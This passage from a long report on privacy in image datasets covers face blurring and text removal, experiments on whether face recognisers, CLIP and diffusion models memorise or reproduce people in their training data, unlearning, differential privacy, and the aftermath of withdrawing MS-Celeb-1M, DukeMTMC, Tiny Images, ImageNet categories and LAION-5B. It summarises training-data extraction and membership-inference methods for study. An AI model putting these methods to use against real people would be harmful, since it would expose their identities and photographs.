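| Unsafe2Safe, instruction and safe caption | 92.9% | 80.7% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unsafe2Safe, instruction only | 94.8% | 77.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

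Unsafe2Safe changed faces more than the other two methods did, and it was far better at removing text, which they mostly leave alone. Removing text matters because blurring a face leaves names and addresses in the picture. On Caltech101, Unsafe2Safe lowered accuracy little or not at all. On Indoor67, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 or 6.8 points with these instructions and by at least 2 points in every other version that Dinh and Jin tried, while the two older methods didn't lower it at all. Dinh and Jin describe the accuracy as comparable to training on the original pictures, which is fair for objects but generous for rooms. The posters and signs that could identify a place may also help a classifier recognise what kind of place it is.

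The first step is to find the private details. In a test on pictures whose private details were already known, the checking model flagged 97.5% of the private pictures, and about a fifth of the pictures it flagged had nothing private in them. Wrong flags only cause unnecessary edits, but missing 2.5% of the private pictures would leave a great many of them in a dataset the size of CommonPool.

The editing is also incomplete. Dinh and Jin used a model to score from 0 to 100 how well the edits had dealt with the private details. On flagged pictures from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Unsafe2Safe averaged about 37 and FaceAnonSimple less than 2. That is a clear improvement, but 37 is still too low to call the results safe. The scores also come from a single model, and a better test would ask people who know the subjects whether they can still recognise them.

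CommonPool is distributed as a table of URLs, which lead to the original pictures. To distribute edited pictures instead, a curator would have to publish them as an archive or trust every user to run the editing software.

For some datasets it may be simpler to leave people out. Yang and colleagues mention that Asano and colleagues did this in 2021 with a collection of unlabelled pictures. Removing every picture with a marked face would shrink ILSVRC by about a sixth. Most bird and insect categories would hardly change, but "bridegroom" and "volleyball" would almost disappear.

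## Experiments on what trained models reveal about people in their data

Blurring or deleting a picture in a dataset affects only models trained afterwards. Training produces a separate file of numbers, and the finished model runs from that file without the pictures. Training adjusts the same numbers in response to many pictures, so no set of numbers belongs to one photograph and could be deleted with it.

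A model does not contain every photograph it was trained on. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has 890 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 160 million pictures, so it has fewer than six numbers per picture. It can retain only a little information about most pictures, but it retains much more about some.

### Are people in the training data easier to recognise?

Dulhanty and Wong tested this on ArcFace, an open-source face-recognition model trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that had about 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people. They took their test photographs from VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset. They compared the names in the two datasets and found 5,902 people in both and 3,229 only in VGGFace2. From each group they picked 500 men and 500 women at random, with 50 photographs of each person.

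They then hid one photograph of a person among 1,027,058 distractor photographs from MegaFace. They gave the model the person's other 49 photographs, one at a time, and checked how high it ranked the hidden one. They repeated this with each of the 50 photographs as the hidden one, for a total of 2,450 searches per person and 2.45 million per group.

| People searched for | Correct first match | Match in first 10 | Match in first 100 |
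|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the training data | 79.71% | 90.82% | 92.72% |
| All, outside it | 75.73% | 86.58% | 89.22% |
| Men, in the training data | 78.50% | 90.92% | 92.52% |
| Men, outside it | 77.30% | 88.59% | 90.59% |
| Women, in the training data | 80.93% | 90.73% | 92.92% |
| Women, outside it | 74.17% | 84.57% | 87.84% |

The gap in first matches is 4 percentage points overall, 6.8 for women and 1.2 for men. The paper gives no margins of error, and with 500 men in each group, a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training data may have contained more men than women, which would help the model recognize men it was not trained on.

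Fame could explain some of the gap. People who appear in both datasets are probably better known than people who appear in one, and the web may have sharper pictures of them and fewer mislabeled ones. The model might then have done better on them even without training on them. The paper also describes no check for photographs that were in both datasets, so the model may have trained on some of the test pictures. On the other hand, matching people by name puts someone in the wrong group if the datasets spell the name differently, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

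People in the training data were easier to find, but the experiment does not show that their inclusion was the reason. Being left out of the training data gave people little protection, since the model still ranked the right photograph first, ahead of a million others, three times out of four.

### Training with and without the same people

A better test is to train one model on data that includes a group of people and another on data that leaves them out, then try both on the same photographs, so that fame and picture quality can't affect the comparison. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, using Labeled Faces in the Wild and another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. They checked 24,000 pairs of pictures by hand and found that 47% of the people in the test photographs were also in the training data.

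They trained six face-recognition methods without these people, and again with them but without the same number of others. The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Including the people made almost no difference on the original test, where every model scored above 99.7%. On harder versions, accuracy rose by an average of about 0.6 points when the faces had artificial masks and 1.0 point when the pictures had noise designed to confuse the software. (The paper's own averages for these two tests, 1.01 and 0.95, repeat the results of a single method.)

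These gains appeared only after Wu and colleagues corrected the training data, in which one person's pictures were sometimes filed under two or more identities. Without that correction, including the people brought no average gain on the three easier tests. This makes sense, because such errors train a model to treat pictures of the same person as pictures of different people.

Most face-recognition systems have to be stricter than these tests. They accept two photographs as the same person only if their similarity passes a threshold, and a higher threshold keeps out more strangers but misses more genuine matches. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured how familiar faces affect results at high thresholds. They tested a model trained on WebFace42M, which has 42 million pictures of about 2 million people, on the version of MS-Celeb-1M used to train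 ArcFace. Their software flagged 88.6% of the people in the test as also being in WebFace42M.

They then removed the flagged people and some duplicates from the test, without changing the model. At a threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in a million, the share of genuine matches that the model missed rose 13.9-fold, from 1.38% to 19.14%. At a threshold of one in 10,000, it rose 3.6-fold. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

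Part of the increase comes from the change in threshold. The model tells familiar people apart very well, so a test full of them allows a lower threshold than unfamiliar people require. This matters for comparing benchmark scores, but a system in use normally has one threshold for everybody. With the original threshold, the model missed 4.72% of genuine matches among the remaining people, 3.4 times the original rate.

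Even this probably overstates the effect of inclusion. The random removals rule out the size of the test as an explanation, but not fame or picture quality. WebFace42M's curators also took some of their initial names from MS-Celeb-1M's list, then deleted some people whose pictures looked too much like someone else's. Some of the people left in the test may therefore have been hard to recognise from the start.

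The retraining experiment is the best evidence that being in the training data itself makes a person easier to recognise, and it found a small effect. The effect may well be larger at strict thresholds, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

### Near-copies from image generators

Unlike a face-recognition model, an image generator produces pictures, and it might reproduce one it was trained on. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, learn by removing noise added to training pictures. They make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a written description.

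For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training pictures. They found 94 near-copies using a strict measure of pixel difference. The paper reports that checking by eye raised the total to 109, but it mentions only 13 additional pictures, which would make 107. In 58% of the near-copies, the main subject was a recognisable person.

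Stable Diffusion reproduced about one in 3,200 of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in its training data, which researchers tested because they were the likeliest to be reproduced. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated pictures. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the top 1,000 are more extreme cases than the top 350,000. The researchers also tried the most unusual training pictures. Imagen reproduced 3 out of 500, and each of those 3 appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000.

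The researchers knew the captions in advance. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies generally relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training set. An outsider often has neither, although anyone can read the captions in a public collection like LAION-5B.

Nasr and colleagues also tried a milder test, called membership inference, on diffusion models trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. This test tries to determine only whether a model trained on a given picture. It correctly identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For ordinary classifiers, the best comparable figure was below 20%. The test can therefore detect that a model trained on a picture even if the model would never reproduce it.

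### Why duplicates matter

Each extra copy of a picture gives training another chance to adjust the model's parameters in the same direction. Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion reproduced had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training data, but this is partly because the researchers had looked for duplicated pictures, so it doesn't show that 100 copies are necessary. When they added pictures of random noise to a small model's training data, some reached the test's highest possible memorisation score after only two insertions.

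Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and trained a model on the rest. The number of training pictures that turned up among a million generated ones fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger improvement in models like Stable Diffusion, where duplication and copying seemed more closely linked. But *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that newer generators still produced largely intact copies of training pictures, even when their developers had removed duplicates.

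Duplicates increase memorisation, but so do rare examples and larger models, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which is mainly about language models. An image generator is still much more likely to reproduce a publicity portrait that hundreds of websites have copied than a family snapshot posted once. But the family can't control how often others repost the snapshot, and web-scraped collections such as LAION-400M contain many duplicates.

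### What ImageNet models remember

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), Meehan, Bordes and colleagues looked for memorisation in models that learn from ImageNet pictures without labels. These models learn partly by matching different crops of the same picture, so they may link a background to the particular object in front of it.

The researchers trained two such models on separate sets of ILSVRC pictures. They then took a patch of background, such as water, from a training picture and tested whether each model connected it with the object elsewhere in the picture. Both models might connect water with boats or waterbirds, because these often appear together. The researchers counted a picture as memorised if only the model trained on it made the right connection.

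After 1,000 passes through the data with a training method called VICReg, the model was right where the other model was wrong for more than 15% of the pictures. The reverse happened for less than 5%, and could only be luck. The researchers subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that the model had memorised at least 10% of its training pictures.

How much a model memorised depended heavily on its training. The main memorisation score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000, but hardly changed when the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures. Some other training methods produced much less memorisation. The models could also retain details that the labels left out. ILSVRC has a single category for badgers, but one model, using only the background, correctly linked some pictures to European badgers and others to American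 badgers.

Meehan and colleagues used the face-blurred version of ILSVRC and showed that blurring a face doesn't stop a model from memorising the rest of the picture. Their results aren't direct evidence about faces. The researchers warn that a model might also connect someone's face with a place or an activity, but they didn't test this, and anyone trying to exploit such a link would already need part of the photograph.

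Later studies found something similar in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), Jayaraman and colleagues showed that CLIP models could memorise objects in training pictures even when the captions didn't mention them. The researchers could reduce this, but doing so made the model somewhat less useful. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports reducing memorisation in CLIP without this loss of usefulness. The two studies measured memorisation differently, so it isn't clear that the newer method would do as well on the older test.

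### Connecting names with faces

Captions often name the people in photographs, so a model trained on captioned photographs may learn what a named person looks like. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022). They showed CLIP models up to 30 photographs of a celebrity and had the models choose from 1,000 names, using 21 wordings of the text prompt. They counted the person as recognised if the models chose the correct name most often with at least one wording.

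In a controlled test, researchers added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities to a dataset of 2.8 million pictures and left out another 100 celebrities. With 75 pictures of each person, the models recognised more than 95% of those included and fewer than 2% of those left out. With ten pictures of each, they recognised about two-thirds. One model recognised 24.9% of the people after training on a single picture of each, which is the most worrying result for people who are not famous.

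A single picture would probably matter less in a larger collection. The researchers also tested models trained on LAION-400M, using 144 people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. These models recognised at least 69% of them, and the largest recognised about three in five of those who appeared 25 to 50 times. There were no false positives, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had found only eight suitable people who were not in the dataset. Even a test that wrongly flagged a quarter of people outside the dataset would make no mistakes on eight of them about one time in ten.

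Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use the test to find out whether a company had trained on their pictures. A positive result would be useful evidence, but a negative one would mean little because the test missed three-quarters of the people with one picture in the training data.

More recent work tests whether an image generator can draw a person from their name. Such a picture can invade the person's privacy even if it doesn't copy any particular photograph. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) chose 1,269 people from Wikipedia, from the very famous to the fairly obscure, and generated four pictures of each with four models, two from the Stable Diffusion XL family and two from the newer FLUX.1 family. They then used a face-recognition program to compare these pictures with a real photograph of the person.

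The models generally produced better likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. When a model didn't recognise a name, it generated a plausible but made-up face. The researchers also invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and tested whether the real name could be identified from the generated faces. For the least famous tenth of the people, this was about as accurate as guessing.

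The Stable Diffusion XL models reproduced more real faces than the FLUX.1 models. For example, they produced a fair likeness of the actor Casey Wilson, while the FLUX.1 models produced a different person's face. Some users have speculated that FLUX.1's developers removed names from the captions, but the training data isn't public. The measurements are less reliable for some groups. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human judgements for white people, but only 0.36 for Asian people.

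The main change since 2023 is that researchers have moved from looking for copies of single pictures to looking for likenesses, which a model can produce without copying any picture. The results are reassuring for people with little online presence, though even the most obscure people in this test had a Wikipedia page and a photograph. The results are weaker evidence about today's best systems, because all four generators date from 2023 or 2024 and the study didn't test chatbots that answer questions about pictures.

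### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove a picture's influence from a model is to delete the picture and every duplicate, then retrain the model from scratch. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of doing this for one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, and few developers would pay that each time somebody asked for a photograph to be removed.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation. The developer alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a certain example. One way is to train it further to do badly on that example, while also training it on others so that it keeps its general abilities.

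Ideally, researchers would compare the altered model with one retrained without the removed picture. The two should respond similarly to that picture and perform equally well on everything else. A membership test should also be no more likely to identify the removed picture as training data than a picture the model had never used. Retraining is often too expensive, so researchers may only check whether the altered model still produces the unwanted content, which is a much weaker test. A generator might stop drawing someone when given their name but still draw them from a description, or after a small amount of further training.

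Lohanimit and colleagues cite a 2024 study of image generators by Suriyakumar and colleagues as evidence that models don't fully forget what they have learned. In that study, further training on apparently unrelated pictures could bring back concepts that unlearning had removed. A model that passes a test of unlearning at release can therefore fail it after a user adapts the model for another purpose.

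Meehan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model further to classify pictures. Memorisation fell during the first few passes, then climbed almost to its original level by the twentieth. This wasn't a test of unlearning, and the model was seeing the same pictures again, so the rise is less surprising. But it shows that an early drop in memorisation may not last.

### Limiting each picture's influence from the start

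Differential privacy works during training, before anyone has asked for a picture to be removed. The developer limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. The aim is to make the finished model about equally likely with or without that example. Leaving out a small allowance for failure, the guarantee is:

probability of a given result with the example ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it

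The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the guarantee is. If ε is 0.1, including a picture can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 50, the limit is about 5 followed by 21 zeros times as likely, which hardly restricts anything.

Nasr and colleagues tried differentially private training on their CIFAR-10 diffusion models, and it failed every time, even with ε at around 50. They mention other work that trained small diffusion models this way with little loss of quality, so the failure may have been specific to their set-up. The result dates from 2023, and methods may have improved since.

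Differential privacy normally limits the influence of each picture rather than each person. If somebody appears in 100 pictures, the ε for their combined influence is 100 times as large, which can make a strong guarantee almost meaningless. A developer could treat all of a person's pictures as one example, but would first have to work out who was in each picture, probably with face recognition.

Differential privacy's one clear advantage over unlearning is that it also covers people who never learn they are in the dataset. Neither method would stop a face-recognition system from recognising someone. At best, unlearning could make a model behave as if it had never trained on a person. Dulhanty and Wong's model had never trained on the 1,000 people in their second group, and it still found most of them.

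## What happened to datasets after they were withdrawn

Curators who withdraw a dataset stop distributing it, but they can't delete the copies others have already downloaded, or the derivative datasets and models made from those copies. Several collections of people's pictures disappeared from their makers' websites in 2019 and 2020, mostly after investigators exposed them. The best evidence of what happened next comes from a Princeton University study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which traced the use of two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, through hundreds of research papers.

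### Tracing two withdrawn datasets

Researchers who use a dataset usually cite the paper that introduced it, so Peng and colleagues began with the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC. To find researchers who used a derivative and cited only that, they searched these papers for mentions of derivatives and added the papers that cited any derivative with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 they had 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC.

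A paper can cite a dataset without using it, so Peng read a sample of about a fifth of the papers and recorded which data, if any, each had used. In the MS-Celeb-1M sample, 179 of 276 papers had used the dataset, a derivative or a model trained on it. In the DukeMTMC sample, 114 of 275 had. The researchers also looked for copies of the data and for trained models on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

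The researchers found the original MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, although Microsoft's licence prohibited redistribution. They also found five derivative datasets containing its images and 20 GitHub repositories with models trained on it. For DukeMTMC, they found no copy of the original and no trained models, but two derivatives containing its images were still available.

The table shows how papers published in 2020, the year after both withdrawals, had used the data.

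| Source of the data | Uses of MS-Celeb-1M | Uses of DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |

Since the sample covers a fifth of the papers, these totals suggest about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in that year. Both estimates are probably low, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative. They also leave out companies that used the data without publishing.

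One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounts for 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses. It contains pictures of pedestrians cropped from the campus footage, for software that recognises the same person on different cameras. If its makers had also taken it down, most of these researchers would have lost their source. Stopping the use of MS-Celeb-1M would have been much harder because nearly half of its uses were through models trained on it. People who download such a model never handle the photographs and may not know which ones were used to train it.

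Peng and colleagues conclude that withdrawal has a limited effect. Their counts show that use continued, but not how much use the withdrawals prevented, because the study has no estimate of how often researchers would have used the two datasets if they had stayed online. Peng and colleagues also note that some of the 2020 papers may describe work that began before the withdrawals. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derivatives, and called the removal "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns". That seems too harsh, since they later failed to find the original dataset anywhere.

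(The post dates the removal to June 2019, as does Undark's *Limits to Growth* (2021). Duke had closed the website in April, and the apology followed in June.)

Users could easily have misunderstood both withdrawals. Neither Microsoft nor the Duke team asked people to stop using the data. The Duke apology appeared in a student newspaper, while visitors to the dataset's web address got an error message. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where to get one of the datasets after it was withdrawn. Two of the posts mentioned or linked to the privacy investigations, so their writers had at least some idea why the data was gone.

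### Copies in use since 2020

Academic Torrents users download pieces of a file from one another, so a dataset stays available as long as somebody keeps sharing it. Microsoft could close its own website, but it had no similar way to stop people from sharing the dataset on this network.

Researchers also shared the pictures openly. In October 2019, six months after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, the organisers of the Lightweight Face Recognition Challenge gave contestants a cleaned version of it, MS1M-RetinaFace, to train on. The Princeton researchers found this and other versions freely available.

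A December 2022 recount in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found only four software projects that used MS-Celeb-1M, compared with the 21 repositories in the Princeton study. The paper took this apparently steep decline as a sign that use of withdrawn datasets was falling.

The two searches were too different to support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name together with "GitHub", while Peng and colleagues searched for model names and followed links from research papers to the software. Programmers often shorten MS-Celeb-1M to "ms1m", and a project page may give only the model's name, so Chen and colleagues could easily have missed projects that the older search would have found. Their recount is more useful as a minimum. It found 25 projects that used one of seven withdrawn datasets, including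 eight for MegaFace and four for Brainwash, the footage from the San Francisco café.

Wu and colleagues used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M in their 2024 retraining experiment, and Dai and colleagues tested their model on another cleaned version in 2026, seven years after Microsoft withdrew the dataset. Both groups were studying how familiar faces distort test results, which is a better reason than most to use the pictures, but their work shows that researchers can still get them and publish the results. Nobody seems to have repeated the Princeton count for 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear whether such use is now common.

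### Tiny Images and CIFAR-10

The curators of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million very small pictures, went furthest in discouraging further use. They withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane criticised its offensive labels. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, they promised never to put it back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and "delete any existing copies of the dataset that may have been downloaded". They said they had not cleaned it by hand because the pictures were so numerous and so small.

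The curators of Tiny Images removed the whole dataset from its official site, explained why clearly, and asked users to delete their copies. Copies whose owners did not do so still contain all the pictures and labels. Peng and colleagues praised the notice as clearer than the other two but did not trace what happened to the dataset afterward, so there is no count of how many people deleted it. VentureBeat reported that Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 citations of Tiny Images, which gives a rough idea of how many researchers the curators needed to reach. Chen and colleagues found two software projects that still used it in 2022.

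The best-known derivative of Tiny Images is CIFAR-10, which uses some of its pictures with new labels. CIFAR-10 stayed available, and researchers still use it as a standard test. Yang and colleagues used it to check the effects of face blurring, and Nasr and colleagues used it to study memorisation.

Keeping CIFAR-10 makes some sense if the labels were the problem, because other people had labelled its pictures from scratch, in ten categories of animals and vehicles. But new labels don't address the use of people's pictures without consent, which Prabhu and Birhane had also raised. That objection is stronger for CIFAR-100, which has pictures from the same collection, because its hundred categories include "baby", "boy" and "girl". The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, though, so recognising a stranger in one would usually be difficult.

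### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's makers removed only part of their dataset. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of the full collection, but not of the ILSVRC subset. That September, in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, they announced that they had judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories offensive or potentially offensive, and would remove them along with 600,040 images. They also planned to remove categories that a picture can't really show, such as "philanthropist". The new version of the full dataset came out in March 2021.

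By then the removal had grown to more than a million images, about 7% of the collection. Luccioni and Crawford count 2,674 removed categories and 158 remaining, while the ImageNet team gives 2,702 removed. The removals addressed only labels; the team did not ask whether the people shown had agreed to be in the dataset, and it took no action on people who appeared incidentally in other categories.

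The team removed categories, so a picture could remain if it also had another label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from the removed categories elsewhere in the new version. Some had moved from "songstress" to "singer", a fairly harmless change, but others had moved from "cover girl" to "G-string" and from "lover" to "bosom". The clean-up left the pictures of these women in the dataset, under labels that are arguably worse. Thousands of other pictures in the new version show identifiable people, including children.

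In 2019, the ImageNet team published the identification numbers of the unsafe categories, which anyone with an old copy could have used to delete them. The team announced the change in a notice on the project's website in March 2021, but the notice included no request to delete those categories or stop using the old version. Five years later, it was still the latest announcement on ImageNet's home page.

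Of the 65 models that Luccioni and Crawford examined, 24 used the 2011 version of ImageNet, which the official site no longer offers. Another 32 used Google's in-house version, and six used Microsoft's. Both in-house versions keep the removed categories, and Google's is based on the 2011 release with two categories added. Closing the downloads made little difference to companies that already had the files. Twenty of the models trained on Google's version date from 2020, when outsiders couldn't download the full dataset from the official site.

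### LAION-5B and its replacement

LAION-5B was a more urgent case because it involved material that is illegal to possess. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION took the dataset down that month. On 30 August 2024, it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against lists from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada and from the Stanford group (LAION, 2024).

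The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that the check led to the removal of 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million. The lists cover suspected abuse material that the organisations already knew about, so unreported abuse images could remain. Matching links against such lists also does not remove ordinary family photographs or captions with people's names and addresses. Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, "research" and the more heavily filtered "research-safe".

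Anyone who used an earlier copy of the dataset to build a training set has the images themselves, not just the links. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The Stanford group called on these people to delete their training sets or work with intermediaries to clean them, according to Fortune (2023).

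Users therefore got a clear public warning, though more from Stanford and the press than from a notice attached to their copies. Unlike users of MS-Celeb-1M, they also got a replacement that was almost identical for research purposes. Someone with the old table of links can compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one omits. People are more likely to give up an old version if they lose nothing by switching, which is probably the best argument for a cleaned re-release.

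The Stanford group also wanted developers to retire models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). As with the datasets, the removal stopped one source of downloads but did not affect existing copies.

The replacement is in use. In a 2026 snapshot, Hugging Face recorded 4,269 downloads in a month for the English "research-safe" version on LAION's dataset page, which requires users to share their contact details. LAION's collection page showed a similar number for the less filtered English version. The research-safe version's page also lists models as trained on the dataset, including three from the Idefics family that their developers last updated in 2023, before the dataset's release in 2024. The new dataset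 probably took over the old one's web address, along with its list of models. A reader could easily conclude from the page that these three models were trained on the cleaned version.

### The dispute over withdrawal

Supporters of withdrawal argue that every new download creates another copy that nobody can recall, and that taking the dataset down prevents the easiest downloads. They also argue that it lets curators say publicly that people should not use the data, which conferences and journals can then enforce as a rule. There is no serious argument for leaving up links to abuse material.

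One objection to withdrawal is that outsiders need to be able to study datasets that have shaped systems people encounter in everyday life. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, worried about "inaccessible or disappearing datasets". They proposed that future researchers have access in ways that don't cause further harm, but left the details to later work.

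Withdrawing a dataset can make it harder to audit. Most of what is known about the people in these collections comes from audits of data that anyone could download. Human Rights Watch published its findings about Brazilian and Australian children in LAION-5B while the dataset was officially offline, so it presumably used an existing copy or had done the search earlier. A group starting from scratch then would have found the work much harder.

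Auditors could examine a withdrawn dataset without a public download link if a university or archive kept one copy and let researchers apply to see it. This would preserve most of the benefit of access without giving everyone else the pictures. Curators could also leave the documentation online. When the websites for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC closed, the datasets' licences disappeared from official sources. People with copies could keep using them as before, but outsiders lost the easiest way to check which uses were allowed.

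The other objection is that withdrawal does not address the causes. The photographs stay on the web, and other curators can collect them again. DataComp CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both were built from the same web archive. Hong and colleagues report half a million downloads of the DataComp datasets in October 2024 alone, although this figure includes small subsets. Withdrawing LAION-5B could not have kept a photograph out of CommonPool, which had come out eight months before the withdrawal. This is a good reason to take other measures as well, but not to keep offering a particular dataset.

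### Notices and lists

Peng and colleagues recommend that curators say explicitly when they withdraw a dataset, and try to make the withdrawal visible wherever copies or derivatives remain. Conferences could then require researchers to check whether their data had been withdrawn. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), summarised in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), proposes that curators publish their reasons and a timeline, allow appeals and restrict later access.

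Some datasets have no active curators to publish a notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations could keep lists of withdrawn datasets in such cases. These bodies would have to be open about their reasons, since their motives may differ from the original developers'.

Retracted scientific papers are a useful comparison, because journals have long published retraction notices and databases collect them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of research, listed 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 397 (53%) were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction.

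A central list of retractions evidently doesn't stop people from citing retracted papers. It may still stop some of them from relying on those papers, since a later paper can cite a retracted one to warn about it. The researchers tried to check how the citing papers used the retracted ones, but their method failed its accuracy test. A notice about a withdrawn dataset could work better, since training on its pictures is a deliberate step that reviewers can ask about directly.

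To check whether a paper used a withdrawn dataset, reviewers would need to know which data it used. Peng and colleagues could not tell in 42 of 446 cases, often because the paper confused a dataset with one of its derivatives. Only six of 60 papers they checked gave a web address for the data. None of the 38 datasets in that part of the study had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to scientific papers. A list of withdrawn datasets would also have to name the derivatives, or a search for DukeMTMC-ReID might find nothing.

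### Access controls and version numbers

Curators can ask users to register before downloading a dataset. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) gives ImageNet's sign-in as an example and notes that registration lets curators track who has the data. If curators later withdraw the dataset, they can also use the registration list to contact those users. For riskier data, Peng and colleagues suggest that curators decide on each request separately, as the organisers did for the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest using sensitive data about children's lives.

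Adding a sign-in page after years of open downloads achieves much less than restricting access from the start. Duke's ethics board had approved access on request only. If the team had followed that condition, it would have known in 2019 whom to contact, and might have stopped some derivatives from appearing. Registration also does little to stop users who ignore the terms, and Luccioni and Crawford found several versions of ImageNet on file-sharing sites.

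Version numbers would make it easier to see who has switched. People use the name "ImageNet" for at least five official versions and several unofficial ones, and a popular software library offers 25. If a paper says only "trained on ImageNet-21K", readers can't tell whether the data included the removed person categories. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that sites hosting datasets enforce version numbers and keep a page at a dataset's DOI after its withdrawal. Such a page for the old LAION-5B would have prevented the confusion over the Idefics models. People could still choose the older data, however, and companies that rely on in-house copies might never see the version numbers.

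### Licences that bind derivatives

A licence can require people who adapt a dataset to keep its restrictions. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons licence of this kind, and all four derivative datasets that Peng and colleagues checked kept its ban on commercial use. Four of seven derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M kept that dataset's ban. Repositories of trained models kept the restriction much less often, in only three of 21 cases for models trained on MS-Celeb-1M and three of 12 for those trained on ImageNet.

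Only nine of the other 18 MS-Celeb-1M repositories had commercial licences, although the study's summary says that all 18 did. The remaining nine had no licence, and having no licence doesn't give anyone permission for commercial use.

It is unclear whether a restriction on data also covers a model trained on it. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used software library, told users that its lawyers thought such models might differ enough from the data to be used commercially, but that there was no official answer. In another discussion, a user wrote that nearly everyone assumed the restrictions did not apply, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". These comments come from only 14 online discussions, so they are weak evidence of what companies generally do. Curators could avoid some of the uncertainty by stating in the licence what people may do with trained models.

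Licences are less useful for withdrawing a dataset. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so earlier users kept their permission to share and adapt the data after Duke closed its website. Microsoft's licence banned all redistribution, but copies and derivatives still spread. A better licence would specify what users must do when a dataset is withdrawn, such as deleting the data and taking down derivatives, and somebody would have to enforce it.

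### Long-term stewards

Someone has to carry out all of these measures for years after the original researchers have moved on. Peng and colleagues call this stewardship and want curators, conferences and users to share it. Curators told them that making datasets already earns too little credit, and that more duties might discourage people from making them. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) raises a similar objection to independent stewards, who would struggle to find funding and recognition in a field that rewards new results.

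A large host could do some of this work by registering users, keeping old versions separate and contacting everyone affected by a withdrawal. Hugging Face already does parts of this for LAION. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan argues for giving a role to a planned American facility that would provide academics with data and computing power. Hosting of this kind would work best for new datasets, since no host can contact the people who downloaded MS-Celeb-1M from Microsoft or from one another.

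## What happens when one person asks to be removed

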